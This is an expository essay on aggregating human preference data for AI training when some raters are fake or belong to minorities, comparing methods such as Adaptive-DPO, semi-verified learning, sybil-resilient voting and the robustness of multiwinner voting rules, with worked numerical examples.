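Agreement with other raters is no safer as a test. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe an attack that works whenever fewer than half the raters are reliable. The attackers copy the reliable raters' ballots and shuffle the names of the items. The fake group then has the same spread of opinion and internal agreement as the real one, so no calculation on the ballots can separate them. A developer who flags suspiciously similar ballots can miss an attacker who adds variation, and may flag members of a congregation who discussed the questions beforehand.

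*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes sorting raters into groups by agreement for subjective language tasks. This avoids treating every dissenter as an error. The paper traces disagreement to poor task design or careless raters, to ambiguous texts, and to real differences in perspective. But twenty accounts running the same script would also form a very coherent group.

### Adaptive-DPO

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, identify minority labels in a dataset of choices between AI-generated images by how well each label fits a model. They attribute these labels partly to mistakes and partly to unusual but valid tastes. For one pair, they asked 25 people which image was better, and 18 preferred the one the dataset records as the loser.

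Their method, Adaptive-DPO, changes how much each pair counts in DPO. During training it keeps M versions of the model, made up of the current one and running averages of earlier ones. For each pair of images, ℓₘ is how much more strongly version m favours the labelled winner than the original model did. The method then computes two measures:

c = 1 − (the average of σ(ρℓₘ) over the M versions)

s = the variance of ℓₘ across the M versions

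Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ρ is a scale factor. The first measure, c, is close to 1 when the versions have learned to favour the labelled loser. The second, s, is large when the versions differ, which suggests that the pair is hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues call them "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model, and neither measure uses any information about the person who chose. The pair's weight in training is

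1 / (1 + k × s × c)

With k = 10, the value used in the experiments on the smaller image model, a product s × c of 0.1 halves the weight. The method also sets a wider target margin for pairs where the product is small.

The reasoning is that a model learns common patterns first, so it tends to disagree with labels that break them. However, if every version rejects a label by the same amount, s is zero and, because the measures are multiplied, the label keeps its full weight.

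Zhang and colleagues tested the method by flipping randomly chosen labels before training Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The table gives ImageReward scores, which are automatic estimates of how much people would like an image. The model scored −0.15 before any preference training.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
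| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Even with 30 percent of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on the original data. The improvement was much smaller on a larger model, SDXL, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.95.

The experiments don't separate error from real disagreement. They simulate mistakes by flipping labels at random, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels follow other patterns. On the original data, the method lowers the weight of any label it flags as suspicious, whether the label is a mistake or a real preference. The scores also can't show whether this hurt anyone, because they come from models of what people generally like. If seven of 25 people prefer one image for good reasons, a method that ignores them could still score higher. Adaptive-DPO is a reasonable way to learn the majority's taste in images, but "minority-aware"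 in the paper's title means that it finds minority labels in order to suppress them.

### A small sample of trusted raters

When the ballots aren't enough to tell a minority from attackers, the developer needs other information, such as the opinions of a few people known to be genuine. In the running example, the developer could draw k people at random from the real population and ask them about A and B. If a fifth of the population prefers B, the chance that none of the k people does is 0.8ᵏ, which falls below 5 percent at k = 14. If only 2 percent prefer B, it takes 149 people to bring that chance below 5 percent.

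Finding one supporter of B shows that some of the support is real, but not how much, because an operator may have added accounts to a genuine community. Estimating B's share to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes a sample of about 250 people. For a single question, the developer could then use their answers and ignore all the other ballots.

The untrusted ballots are more useful when there are too many questions for the trusted sample to answer alone. Charikar and colleagues call learning from both kinds of data semi-verified learning. If their list-decoding algorithm returns m entries, about log m trusted data points are enough to pick the right one. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* gives the number of trusted points as roughly log(1/α) when a share α of the data is genuine.

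The logarithm comes from a short calculation. Suppose each trusted ballot has an 80 percent chance of fitting the right entry better than any particular wrong one. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that a given wrong entry does at least as well over k trusted ballots is at most exp(−0.18k). With m − 1 wrong entries, the total chance of an error is at most

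(m − 1) × exp(−0.18k)

For a list of four, 23 trusted raters bring this below 5 percent. For a list of forty, 37 are enough. If the entries are harder to distinguish, the constant, here 0.18, is smaller and more raters are needed.

The chosen entry can be no more accurate than the best entry in the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the final estimates were inaccurate too. Picking a single entry also assumes that only one group is genuine. If several groups may be genuine, the developer should keep every entry that has enough support among trusted raters.

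A trusted sample can consist of the developer's own judgments. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection when only a share α of the raters is reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one of at most 1/α clusters of that size. The manager rates a few random items and keeps the raters whose preferences fit those ratings best.

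The number of items the manager must rate doesn't grow with the number of raters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager must rate about 1,000 items to find a tenth of all the items whose average quality is within 0.1 of that of the true best tenth. But if a fifth of the raters are reliable, the same theorem requires about 12.5 million ratings from each rater, which is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues say this part of the bound can probably be improved.

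Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use an expert who always answers correctly. Suppose 20 percent of workers are also always right. Attackers make up at most 80 percent, so any answer given by more than 80 percent of workers must be correct. When agreement is lower, the algorithm can ask the expert and drop every worker who was wrong, so attackers can stay only by answering correctly. The number of questions the expert must answer doesn't grow with the dataset, and this also holds in a version for pairwise comparisons. The theorem allows honest workers some mistakes, but when 20 percent of workers are honest, their error rate must be below 1.25 percent.

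This method works well for questions of fact. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents confidently but wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. But on a question of taste, an expert who prefers A would remove all twenty supporters of B, even if they are all genuine.

All these methods violate anonymity. If a trusted rater and an ordinary one exchange ballots, the result may change even though the collection of ballots is the same.

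### A status quo that fake voters cannot replace

A rule can also limit attackers' influence without identifying them. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) does this by giving the status quo an advantage over the other options. Safety means that sybils (fake or duplicate voters) cannot replace the status quo with a proposal that lacks majority support among honest voters. Liveness means that honest voters can replace the status quo if they all want to, however the sybils vote.

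The two definitions determine the supermajority that a proposal needs. Let σ be the share of voters who are fake, and assume that everyone votes. If a share v supports the proposal, up to σ of that support may be fake, so the honest part could be as low as v − σ. Safety requires this to be more than half of the honest voters, or (1 − σ)/2. The proposal should therefore pass only if

v > 1/2 + σ/2

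For liveness, honest voters must be able to reach this threshold on their own. That requires 1 − σ > 1/2 + σ/2, or σ < 1/3. The table shows how much honest support a proposal needs when every fake voter opposes it.

| Fake voters | Votes needed, more than | Honest voters needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

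Fake voters can't force a change, but they can easily block one. If they make up 20 percent of all voters, they can stop a proposal that 70 percent of honest voters want.

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can be both safe and live when a third or more of the voters are fake. Suppose 66 of 99 voters are honest. If all 66 vote for a change and the 33 fake voters oppose it, liveness requires it to pass. The vote is also 66 to 33 if the fake voters and half the honest ones support the change, but the honest voters are then tied, so safety requires the status quo to stay. An anonymous rule can't return both results for the same ballots.

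The limit is stricter when honest voters abstain. Let μ be the share of all voters who are honest but don't vote. In the worst case, where all these abstainers oppose the change, a rule can be safe and live only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. Even with no fake voters, more than half the electorate would have to vote. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible voters did. If the honest people who vote are a random sample of all honest people, the condition in a large population is 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fake ballots must make up less than a third of those cast, whatever the turnout.

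This approach keeps anonymity but gives up neutrality, the equal treatment of all alternatives. The developer also needs an outside estimate of how many voters are fake, which Meir and colleagues suggest getting from a sample.

A minority gains little from this rule. Suppose A is a chatbot's current answer, B is a proposed replacement, and the developer allows for 20 percent fake accounts. B needs more than 60 percent of the ballots, so the twenty raters who prefer B get nothing, whether they are real or fake. They can't protect an answer they like either, since blocking a change takes 40 percent. The rule usefully protects honest majorities from unwanted change, but it doesn't provide proportional representation.

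### Known groups

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can limit the damage that bad data from one group does to another. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, study algorithms that learn to predict yes-or-no labels, where the developer names the groups in advance and the groups may overlap. In their experiments the groups are categories of people in census data, but they could also be communities of raters whose verdicts a system has to predict.

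Suppose an attacker turns a clean dataset of n examples into a corrupted one by changing labels and by adding or deleting examples. Let p be the predictions that the algorithm learns from the clean data, and p′ those it learns from the corrupted data. The algorithm is multigroup robust if, with high probability, the following holds for every named group C:

|population average of (p − p′), with non-members of C counted as 0| ≤ (change in the number of yes labels in C)/n + (number of examples added to or deleted from C)/n + ε

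Here ε is a small allowance for error. Suppose the label is 1 for raters who prefer B, and the eighty and the twenty are named groups. An attacker changes 40 of the eighty's labels from 0 to 1. This would raise a single prediction for everybody from 0.2 to 0.6. A multigroup robust algorithm may raise its prediction for the eighty, but the right-hand side for the twenty is only ε, so its average prediction for them barely changes.

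The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the left-hand side is an average over the whole population. With ε = 0.01, the average prediction for an untouched group can move by up to 0.05 if the group is 20 percent of the population, but by up to 0.5 if it is 2 percent.

The main theorem gives two conditions that together ensure multigroup robustness. The algorithm must be multiaccurate on the data it receives, meaning that in every named group the total of the predictions is within ε₁n of the total of the labels, where n is the number of examples received. In addition, averages in the clean sample must be within ε₂ of the population averages, for every group and every predictor that the algorithm could return. If the corrupted dataset has m examples, the algorithm is then multigroup robust with

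ε = (1 + m/n)ε₁ + 2ε₂

Multiaccuracy keeps the average prediction for a group close to the average of that group's own labels, so changes to data outside the group can't move it much. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any multigroup robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must be multiaccurate.

Their algorithm can start from any existing predictor. It finds a named group whose average error is above a chosen tolerance, shifts that group's predictions by the tolerance in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until no such group remains. Each shift reduces the squared error by at least the square of the tolerance, so the process must end.

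Hu and colleagues tested it on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they changed labels for white men from 0 to 1, ordinary models' predictions became more biased for white women and for Black men and women, whose data they had not touched. The corrected models kept these errors low at similar accuracy. A method that cleans suspicious labels before training worked well against light corruption but less well against heavy corruption.

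Group labels also help recover opinions that competence models lose. Ivey and colleagues' model allows each group its own true label on each item and still estimates how often each rater spams. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's labels with little loss of accuracy for the majority, and its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values. Small groups need many more ratings. Five raters per item gave 92 percent accuracy for a group making up 30 percent of raters, but even fifteen did not match that for a group of 10 percent. With five random raters per item, a group of 10 percent has no member on 59 percent of items.

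On real data, training on the labels that the model inferred for each demographic group improved predictions of how polite people found a text, but made no significant difference to predictions of how offensive they found it.

These methods need accurate group labels, although they can still treat raters within a group anonymously. If twenty fake accounts claim to belong to the community of twenty and vote for A, support for B within that group falls from 100 percent to 50 percent. In a pooled count, the same accounts would lower B's share only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. Tracking communities separately may therefore make it easier for an attacker to silence a particular one. Collecting the labels also requires personal data, which Ivey and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

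### Checking that raters are different people

Identity checks can reduce the number of fake accounts without giving anyone's ballot extra weight. The developer checks that each account belongs to a different person, then passes the ballots to the rule without names. The rule is still anonymous among the people admitted, because swapping two of their ballots doesn't change the result.

Weighting raters by identity makes the result depend on who cast each ballot. An account might count for more because of its email domain, its owner's wealth or the people who vouch for it.

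Even an imperfect check for fake voters can help a great deal. If it reduces their share of the vote from 30 to 5 percent, the honest support needed to overcome their opposition falls from 93 to 55 percent. In a proportional lottery, their operator's chance of winning would also fall from 30 to 5 percent, without reducing any real community's share.

But the check establishes only that someone exists. An operator can pay real people to submit the ballots it wants, and their accounts will pass. The check may also exclude real people unevenly. Suppose fewer of the twenty have the right documents, and the check turns away 30 percent of them but only 2 percent of the eighty. The twenty then make up about 15 percent of the admitted raters, so even a proportional rule will underrepresent them.

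### Power over the outside information

The main objection to using outside information is that whoever supplies it gains power over the result. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable raters as those whose rankings roughly match the manager's own, so a community that ranks items differently is unreliable by definition. Sampling can have a similar effect unintentionally. If supporters of B are 20 percent of the public but only 2 percent of the people from whom a developer draws 14 trusted raters, the sample has a 75 percent chance of containing none of them. The developer would then wrongly conclude that B's supporters were fake.

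Someone also has to decide what counts as the status quo and whether voters can choose it. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that leaving it off the ballot lets the organisers of a vote veto it. In their example, taken from earlier work, nine voters rank four options, including the status quo, s. Three voters rank them a, s, b, c; four rank them c, s, a, b; and two rank them b, s, c, a. Under plurality voting, c wins with four first choices, although five voters prefer s to c. Shapiro and Talmon want every vote to include the status quo, or an option to do nothing if there isn't one. Under that rule, a chatbot developer's previous answer would have an advantage that raters never chose to give it.

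The objection is a good reason to limit and publish such choices. A developer can draw trusted raters by lot from a public register, announce the status quo before collecting ballots, and let communities ask to be on the list of groups. Someone still has to keep the register and decide on the requests. But refusing all outside information leaves power with anyone who can open enough accounts, and that power is harder to challenge than a published list of groups because people may never learn that the accounts exist.

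## Whether proportional rules are easier to overturn

The two sides also disagree about whether proportional representation makes a result less stable. For one question with two answers, neither side has a clear advantage, because the outcome under majority rule flips at a tie, while the odds in the proportional lottery change gradually. For committees, most theoretical and simulation results on stability count against proportional rules. But these results measure how easily a committee's members change, and a group can stay represented even when they do.

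### One swap on one ballot

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, start from the smallest change to a set of rankings, in which one rater swaps two neighbouring answers. A rule's robustness level is the largest number of committee members that one such swap can replace. The robustness radius of a particular election is the smallest number of swaps that changes its result. The level is a kind of sensitivity to tiny changes, and the radius is a kind of breakdown function measured in swaps.

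With k seats, typical rules have a level of either 1 or k. The k-Borda rule, which gives the seats to the k answers with the most Borda points, has level 1. A swap raises one answer's total by one point and lowers its neighbour's by one. All the other answers keep their totals, so none of them can overtake another, and at most one seat changes hands.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule has level k. It scores each committee as a whole, counting only the Borda points that each rater gives to their favourite member. It therefore favours varied committees, in which most raters have at least one member they like.

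With two seats, a single swap can replace both winners. Suppose nine raters rank four answers, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Every rater's top two consist of one answer from the pair a, b and one from the pair c, d. Eight of the raters cover the four possible combinations in both orders, and the ninth ranks a first and c second.

The committee of a and b contains the favourite of five raters and the second choice of the other four, so it scores 15 + 8 = 23. The committee of c and d scores 22. Then one rater who ranked a first and c second swaps them.

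| Committee | Points before the swap | Points after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 23 | 22 |
| c, d | 22 | 23 |
| a, c | 21 | 21 |
| a, d | 21 | 20 |
| b, c | 20 | 21 |
| b, d | 19 | 19 |

The two best committees have no member in common, and every mixed committee is worse because it leaves some raters with only their third choice. When the rule switches from one of the best committees to the other, both members therefore lose their seats at once.

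STV also has level k, because one vote can decide which answer STV eliminates first. Suppose 57 raters fill two seats, so the quota is 20. Answers a, b, c and d have 10 first choices each, e has 9 and f has 8. STV eliminates f, and three of its ballots pass to c, three to d and two to e. Answers a and b now have the fewest votes, so STV eliminates them. Their ballots split evenly between c and d, which win the two seats.

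If one of e's supporters who ranked f second swaps the two, e has 8 votes and f has 9. STV then eliminates e and transfers three of its ballots to a, three to b and two to f. That leaves c and d with the fewest votes. If half of their ballots go to a and half to b, a and b win both seats.

A high level is also related to how hard a rule is to compute. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2022) reports a proof by Bredereck and colleagues that an efficient algorithm can find a winning committee if the rule picks the highest-scoring committee, the score is easy to calculate and the level stays below some constant. The algorithm could start from an election with a known winner, change it into the real one swap by swap, and check only the nearby committees after each swap. Finding a Chamberlin–Courant winner is NP-hard, so that rule's level can't stay below a constant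 unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm.

### Random swaps

The level describes the worst case, so Bredereck and colleagues also simulated elections and measured the average number of random swaps needed to change the committee. They used 200 runs with 50 voters, ten candidates and three seats. The k-Borda rule was the most stable, and the rules that aim for proportionality or diversity were the least stable.

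The wide range of Borda scores plausibly explains k-Borda's stability in these elections. Fifty ballots can give an answer anywhere from 0 to 450 points, so the third and fourth answers will often be many points apart, and one swap changes that gap by at most two. STV begins with first choices, and ten answers share only 50 of those, so the answers at the bottom are often a vote or two apart. Each elimination is another chance for a small change to affect the result.

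The ordering can reverse in the worst case. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) studies rules that elect a single winner and measures the chance that one random swap leaves the winner in place, at the profile where this chance is lowest. With ten answers, it is at least 89 percent for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. For Borda it can be as low as 10 percent. The Borda example uses a profile that rotates the ten answers evenly through the ten places, so all of them tie and nearly any swap puts a new answer ahead. Under plurality, only a swap between first and second place can change the winner.

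k-Borda looks very stable in simulated elections, even though Borda looks very fragile at a perfect tie among ten answers. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that every rule with more than one possible winner has some profile where a single swap changes the result, so fragility at some profile isn't unique to proportional rules.

### Approval ballots

With approval ballots, the smallest change is adding an approval, removing one, or moving one to another answer on the same ballot. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, again find only levels of 1 and k. Plain approval voting has level 1 for all three changes. Chamberlin–Courant and two proportional rules, proportional approval voting (PAV) and Phragmén's rule, have level k for all three. PAV gives a committee 1 point for the first member a rater approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3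 for the third and so on. Under Phragmén's rule, raters earn imaginary money at a constant rate and pool it to buy seats for answers they approve.

One exception suggests that the level doesn't measure proportionality. Satisfaction approval voting resembles plain approval voting, but each rater divides one point equally among the answers they approve. Its level is k for adding or removing an approval. Suppose a and b each lead c and d by a tenth of a point, and one rater approves only a and b. If that rater also approves e, their contribution to a and to b falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and both drop behind c and d. Moving an approval doesn't change the number of approvals on the ballot, so it affects only two totals and the level is 1.

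Sequential rules also have level k. Suppose four raters approve {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, a fifth approves nothing, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The greedy procedure for justified representation picks a and sets aside the two raters who approve it. Among the remaining raters, b has two approvals and c and d have one each, so b takes the second seat. If the fifth rater approves c, the procedure picks c and then d, so one added approval changes both seats. This is the smallest case of a construction in Faliszewski and colleagues' 2022 paper, which works for any number of seats and also covers Phragmén's rule and a greedy version of PAV.

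The same paper tests how often random noise changes the result. For each setting, Faliszewski and colleagues generated 200 elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, then added or removed random approvals. Plain approval voting, greedy PAV and Phragmén's rule have levels of 1, 10 and 10, but their curves were often hard to tell apart. Only the greedy version of Chamberlin–Courant behaved very differently.

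This is evidence that a high level need not make a rule unstable in practice, but no minority in the simulated elections had its own shared set of approvals. Each election started with one set of approvals that all voters shared, and the simulation then redrew some of each voter's approvals at random. A committee of widely approved answers was therefore already fairly representative, even without a proportional rule.

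The same design probably explains a result that Faliszewski and colleagues found counterintuitive. Noise changed the committee more easily when voters approved about 30 of the 100 candidates than when they approved about ten. A shared set of ten candidates fills the ten seats exactly, but when the set has 30, almost equally popular candidates compete for those seats, and the last few often depend on a handful of approvals.

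The disadvantage of proportional rules is clearer in real votes. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund within a budget. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, reran real votes after flipping approvals at random, and recorded how much noise it took to change the result at least half the time. On average, rules that fund the projects with the most approvals, or the most approvals per unit of cost, withstood more noise than two proportional rules, Phragmén's rule and a version of the Method of Equal Shares. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend jointly with others on projects they approve.

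Some results were extremely fragile. In one district's 2019 vote, flipping 0.24 percent of approvals changed the outcome in most trials. Any difference in the list of funded projects counts as a changed outcome, though, whether the city loses one bench or the only project a neighbourhood wanted. As Boehmer and colleagues add noise, they also find that some projects' chance of funding quickly reaches one half and stays there. They treat these projects as tied and suggest that cities could use the analysis to fund some additional projects.

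### Noise around one true committee

Another test is whether a rule can recover a right answer from noisy ballots. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) assumes a true committee and treats each approval ballot as a random estimate of it, with ballots closer to the truth more likely. A rule passes if it returns the true committee given enough ballots. PAV passes for every natural way of measuring closeness, and plain approval voting passes for a wider class of noise than the paper establishes for PAV. Chamberlin–Courant is the least robust.

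Chamberlin–Courant can fail to identify the true committee no matter how many ballots are collected. Suppose the true committee is {a, b}, more raters approve exactly those two answers than any other set, and all other ballots are equally common. Approval voting and PAV both return {a, b}. Chamberlin–Courant gives {a, b} and {a, c} the same score, because a rater who approves a and b has a member they approve on either committee.

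This is a good reason not to use Chamberlin–Courant to find, say, the four most accurate answers to a medical question. It is weak evidence about proportional rules in general, since PAV does well. Like the Mallows model, the test treats disagreement as error, so if a fifth of raters want a different committee, a rule that ignores them scores as more accurate.

### Replacing ballots instead of swapping answers

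A swap is a much smaller change than the attacks that a contamination share measures. Reversing a ranking of ten answers takes 45 adjacent swaps, so an attacker who replaces five of 50 ballots can make changes equivalent to as many as 225 swaps. Random swaps also partly cancel out, while an attacker can direct every change towards the same result.

Under whole-ballot attacks, k-Borda can be the easier rule to overturn. Suppose there are 100 raters and four seats. A group of 56 ranks a, b, c and d above e, f, g and h, and the other 44 do the opposite. Within each group, raters vary the order of each slate evenly, so each answer on the larger group's slate gets 374 Borda points and each answer on the smaller group's slate gets 326. k-Borda therefore gives the larger group all four seats. Every ballot that an attacker switches to the smaller group's slate narrows the gap by an average of 8 points.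 Six switched ballots produce a tie, and seven can give all four seats to the other slate.

Under STV the quota is 21, so each group has two seats. An attacker who wants a third seat for the smaller group must switch 17 ballots, and gains only that seat. STV is more vulnerable to attacks that favor the larger group. Switching five of the smaller group's ballots gives the larger group a third seat, while under k-Borda it already has every seat. k-Borda, which has robustness level 1, can therefore lose its whole committee to an attack that switches 7 percent of the ballots, while the same attack doesn't change the balance between the groups under STV, which has level k.

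The robustness radius for whole ballots would be a better guide to deliberate attacks, but even the version for single approvals is hard to compute. The two papers by Faliszewski and colleagues show that computing it is easy for approval voting but NP-hard for PAV, Chamberlin–Courant and the sequential rules, which is why the 2022 experiments used random changes. This difficulty gives raters little protection, because an attacker doesn't need to find the smallest set of changes that works. Someone with a few spare accounts can make more changes than the minimum.

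### Different members, same groups

In the Chamberlin–Courant example, the swap replaces the whole committee, yet five raters have their favourite answer on it before and after, and the other four have their second choice. In the proof by Bredereck and colleagues, every voter's best member is also a first or second choice on both committees. The change affects raters even less in the approval example, where the four who approved something each have one approved member before and after, and the fifth goes from none to one. The robustness level is 2 in both examples, the highest possible for two seats, but hardly any rater has reason to complain.

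A change in who is selected still matters when the attacker cares about a particular member. A company that wants its product on a list of four recommendations gains a lot by displacing a rival that the same customers like equally well. A public body may want a stable list for its own sake. But someone who objects that proportional rules leave minorities exposed needs evidence about what minorities lose.

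STV's guarantee shows how different the two measures can be. With a quota of 21, a group of 30 raters who all rank d first is sure of a seat unless an attacker alters at least ten of the group's ballots. Changing a few other ballots may decide who fills the other three seats, and STV still has level k, but the group keeps its seat.

### What an experiment would have to measure

A direct test would take honest groups with known preferences, raise the attackers' share of the ballots step by step, and record how much representation each honest group keeps under each rule. None of the studies described here does this. They measure changed committees, replaced members, the chance that a project gets funded, or recovery of a single true committee.

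The same groups of 56 and 44 can illustrate the kind of result such a test would give. Suppose an operator adds accounts that all back a third slate of four answers, which both honest groups rank last. Under approval voting, everyone approves only their own slate.

| Operator's accounts | Share of all ballots | Approval voting: seats for the 56 / the 44 / the operator | STV: seats for the 56 / the 44 / the operator |
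|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| 25 | 20% | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| 57 | 36% | 0 / 0 / 4 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| 68 | 40% | 0 / 0 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

Under STV, the operator wins a seat with far fewer ballots than under approval voting, and the smaller group loses that seat. Approval voting gives the operator no seats until it outnumbers the larger group, then gives it every seat. Which rule is easier to overturn depends on whether the likely attack is closer to 20 or 40 percent of the ballots.

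These groups are unrealistically united, and the operator doesn't adapt to the rule. A proper experiment would need real rankings, groups of several sizes, and attackers who choose the most damaging ballots against each rule. It should also report both how much representation each group loses and how much it has left. The 44 raters, for example, lose nothing under approval voting at any level of attack, because they had no seats before the attack.
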